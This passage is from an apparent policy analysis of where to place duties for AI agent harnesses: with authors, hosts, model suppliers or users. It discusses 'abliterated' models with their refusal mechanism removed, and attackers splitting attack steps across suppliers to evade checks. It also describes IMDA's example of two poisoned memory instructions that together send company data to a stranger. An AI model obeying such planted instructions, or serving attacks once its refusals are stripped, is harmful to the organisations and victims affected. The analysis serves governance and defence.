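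Such a procedure could still make a harness harder to find, which might put off a beginner. The burden would fall on the host, which would have to process the notices, and on testers who had done nothing wrong.

### Hugging Face and models that no longer refuse

Model hosts have a related problem, because people publish altered versions of open-weight models that rarely refuse requests. In 2024, Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. Removing that part makes the model much less likely to refuse, and programmers call the altered model "abliterated". In July 2026, Hugging Face hosted more than 6,500 models with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", according to *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

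Hugging Face prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. In early October, it took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 that its creator had named "abliterated for offensive cyber". The same creator still offered another abliterated GLM-5.3 to anyone who accepted some conditions, and reported that it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other people's models openly advertised for attacks also stayed up. The company did not answer questions about why it had removed only one of them.

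The word "designed" makes this rule depend on the maker's purpose, as EU product law does. This creates the same difficulty, because a creator can remove "offensive cyber" from a model's name without changing what the model does. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program for removing refusals, argues that it merely turns a model into "an answering machine". That description is fair, but such a model will also answer questions from thieves.

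Alan Woodward, a security expert at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but sees a difference between that and offering the finished models to everyone. Hugging Face could act on this view by offering such models only to identified researchers. This would burden people who study refusals, as well as testers whose lawful work ordinary models refuse to do. It would reduce the risk of misuse only by people who would not go to another site or remove the safeguards themselves.

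### What a model supplier can check

A fork of Gatehand can remove the login, the log and every limit on targets, but it still needs a model. If the user pays a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI for one, every prompt goes through that company's servers, whichever version of the harness sent it. The supplier can check who opens an account, ask people who want help with break-ins for proof, and ban accounts it links to attacks.

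Suppose the bank's testing firm applies for verified access. The supplier might ask for the firm's registration, the name of a responsible employee and evidence of its contracts. It could then let the model help that account with work it would refuse to do for others. This would also weaken the main excuse for a harness whose instructions discourage refusals, because lawful testers with verified access would have less need for one.

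As with vetting by an author, the burden would fall most heavily on people such as students, who have no company or client to name. Checking also involves looking at what users send. IMDA warns that an agent may pass a user's files and emails to the model supplier without the user realising. In a penetration test, these would include details of the client's weaknesses, and a supplier that stored them to look for misuse would become a valuable target.

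Dishonest users can get round these checks by submitting false documents or using a stolen account, as some ARTEX users did. A harness can also send successive steps of an attack to different suppliers, so that no supplier sees all of it. A single step may not reveal the attack, because a request to list the services on a network, for example, looks the same from an attacker as from an administrator. Bans still have some value, because each new account takes the attacker time to set up and may leave evidence of who is behind it.

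Open-weight models, which Cairn's attackers already used, are a more serious limit because a thief can run one without any supplier. Stokel-Walker reports that, in September 2026, Anthropic found that GLM-5.3 wrote a working exploit for a known browser flaw in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, the model complied with every harmful request after the researchers removed its safety restrictions.

An agent that succeeds only 12% of the time can keep trying. If the attempts were independent, ten of them would produce at least one working exploit about 72% of the time. The true figure may well be lower, because a model that fails on one flaw will often fail on it again. The test also used known flaws, and a victim who has installed the latest browser update is usually safe from those. Even so, a thief who loses access to the best models can still attack.

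Supplier checks still have some use with open-weight models. Large ones need expensive computers, so many people pay a company to run one for them. That company also receives every prompt, so it could carry out the same checks. A duty that covered only the developers of closed models would leave these companies out and push thieves towards them. A duty that covered both groups would still not reach someone who runs the model on their own hardware.

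### Singapore's advice to OpenClaw users

Of the four, only the user knows what the agent is for and what it can reach. In January 2026, IMDA published a framework for governing AI agents, and in May it applied that framework to OpenClaw, drawing on the experience of other government agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. This guidance is advice rather than law, but it is detailed enough to show what a user's duties might involve.

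A travel agency might want OpenClaw to answer customers' messages and issue refunds. Following IMDA's advice, it would first limit what could go wrong by installing OpenClaw on a separate computer without sensitive files and giving it its own account with few privileges. It would also use one agent for messages and another for refunds, so that a stranger who misled the first could not use it to take money.

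The agency would then decide which actions need a person's approval. Refunds should be among them, because IMDA advises against letting an agent make financial transactions without review. The software should enforce this requirement through its permissions, not only through an instruction in the prompt. Before the launch, an employee would ask the agent to do something forbidden, such as opening the payroll file, and confirm that it could not.

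While the agents were running, the agency would keep permanent logs, install updates promptly and watch for odd behaviour. Restarting an agent that behaved oddly might not be enough, because hidden instructions can survive in its memory. In IMDA's example, an agent's memory holds one instruction to gather all relevant data in one place when preparing a financial report, and another to export any such collection to an outside backup. Each looks harmless, but an agent that followed both would send the company's data to a stranger. The agency should therefore restore the system from a clean copy.

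These duties apply to whoever runs the harness, even if they run a copy or a fork. They would reduce accidents like those of Summer Yue and Chris Boyd, and make it harder for outsiders to take control of an agent. They would not stop a user who intends harm, since a thief could lock the control panel and use a clean machine, as IMDA advises, and still use the agent to steal.

The burden on small organisations could be heavy. By late April 2026, a public database listed more than 400 vulnerabilities connected with OpenClaw, over 100 of them rated high and over 10 critical. Users also have to judge add-on "skills" that strangers publish for it. Security researchers had flagged 824 of these as malicious by mid-February, up from 341 at the start of the month. A travel agency without technical staff could not inspect them properly, so a realistic duty might be to use only skills from publishers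 it has reason to trust.

In some of its advice, IMDA asks users to correct the author's choices, such as the permissive settings and the disappearing log. Having thousands of users make the same correction is wasteful when the author could make it once. But the author cannot know whether an agent will handle refunds, and IMDA rightly recommends stronger safeguards for a business that serves the public than for someone experimenting at home. The sensible division is for authors to provide safe defaults and for organisations to adapt them to the job.

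### Oversight of the software that coordinates agents

A different approach would regulate agents according to how they are built. In *A pragmatic approach to regulating AI agents*, Hacker and Holweg (2026) call for shifting oversight towards the "orchestration layer", the software that coordinates several agents. This layer divides a task into parts, assigns each part to an agent, keeps a shared record, resolves conflicts and can pause for human approval. In Cairn, the harness does much of this through its board of facts and intents.

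They argue for regulating widely reused agents mainly because dealing with a risk once at the source is more efficient than having thousands of organisations that rely on the same agent each assess it. The code around the model also determines which tools an agent can use and how freely it acts, so it may create risks that rules for models don't cover. Some agents use models too small to trigger the AI Act's duties for models, and some do work that is not on its high-risk list. One of their examples is an agent that writes and installs security updates on computers around the world.

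Tech Policy Press' *The EU AI Act Is Not Ready for Agents* identifies a similar gap. It argues that agent providers have only general cybersecurity duties where model providers must address the risks, and that the Act's list of attacks does not reflect newer ones such as prompt injection.

Hacker and Holweg consider closing the gap with a new legal category for general-purpose agents. Whoever built such an agent from a model would have duties covering safe tool use, the limits of the agent's autonomy and the effects of long chains of actions. But they see "no major urgency" for this. In their view, most of the risk usually comes from the model, which the Act already regulates, and another set of rules would burden small companies.

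Hacker and Holweg's proposed changes to the AI Act would place duties mainly on users and model suppliers, without a wholesale shift of oversight to the coordinating software. Organisations that use autonomous agents for high-risk purposes would have to review them at set intervals and document the results. Hacker and Holweg prefer scheduled reviews because a person may be unable to follow an agent that works quickly on many tasks at once. They also want to make clear that an organisation becomes the provider when it puts a general agent to a high-risk use in a regulated product, such as a medical device. Model suppliers would have to give such organisations the information they need to comply.

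Another objection is that free coordinating software may have no accountable owner. The efficiency argument holds only if somebody at the source can carry out the duty. Each Gatehand user assembles a model into an agent separately, and Gatehand's author does not. Under the category that Hacker and Holweg consider, the duty would therefore fall on the testing firm, the student and the thief, and the efficiency of dealing with the risk once would be lost. If lawmakers placed the duty on the volunteer author instead, every fork would also need a responsible maintainer, and many maintainers are anonymous.

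*Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) describes how a single agent can combine a model, a coordinating framework, skills, memory and further agents from different contributors. It concludes that existing, scattered duties need to be made to work together across these contributors, rather than accountability simply being invented from scratch. This approach suits free harnesses better because it doesn't depend on finding one owner for the whole agent.

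The objection is much weaker when an organisation maintains the harness. The OpenClaw Foundation or NVIDIA, for example, could test the coordinating software once on behalf of many users. Like the Cyber Resilience Act's duties for stewards, a duty at this level could cover foundations and companies whose harnesses other organisations rely on. It could leave volunteers out. Such a duty would make the official versions safer but would not reach a thief's private fork.

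### The four places compared

The table compares the duties discussed above, assuming that a law required them and that authorities could find the people concerned. Even together, these duties would not stop a thief who runs an altered harness with an open-weight model on their own computer.

| Place for the duty | Does it still work after copying and changes? | Whom does it burden? | Which risk does it reduce? |
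|---|---|---|---|
| Author | Only where users and forks keep the safeguards | Volunteers and companies that publish code; a login costs little, but separate control of network traffic costs much more | Mainly design; slightly the user, when attackers keep the defaults |
| Host | Partly: a host can disable linked forks on its own site, but not copies elsewhere | The host, and the testers and researchers who lose access | The user, by making tools harder to find; the model, if the host restricts versions that no longer refuse |
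| Model supplier | Yes, for every version that uses the supplier's model; no, if the user runs an open-weight model | The supplier, testers who must prove who they are, and students who may be unable to | The user and the model |
| User | Yes, because the duty applies to whoever runs the harness | Organisations that use agents, especially small ones without technical staff | Mainly design, by preventing accidents and takeovers by outsiders; hardly at all the user who intends harm |
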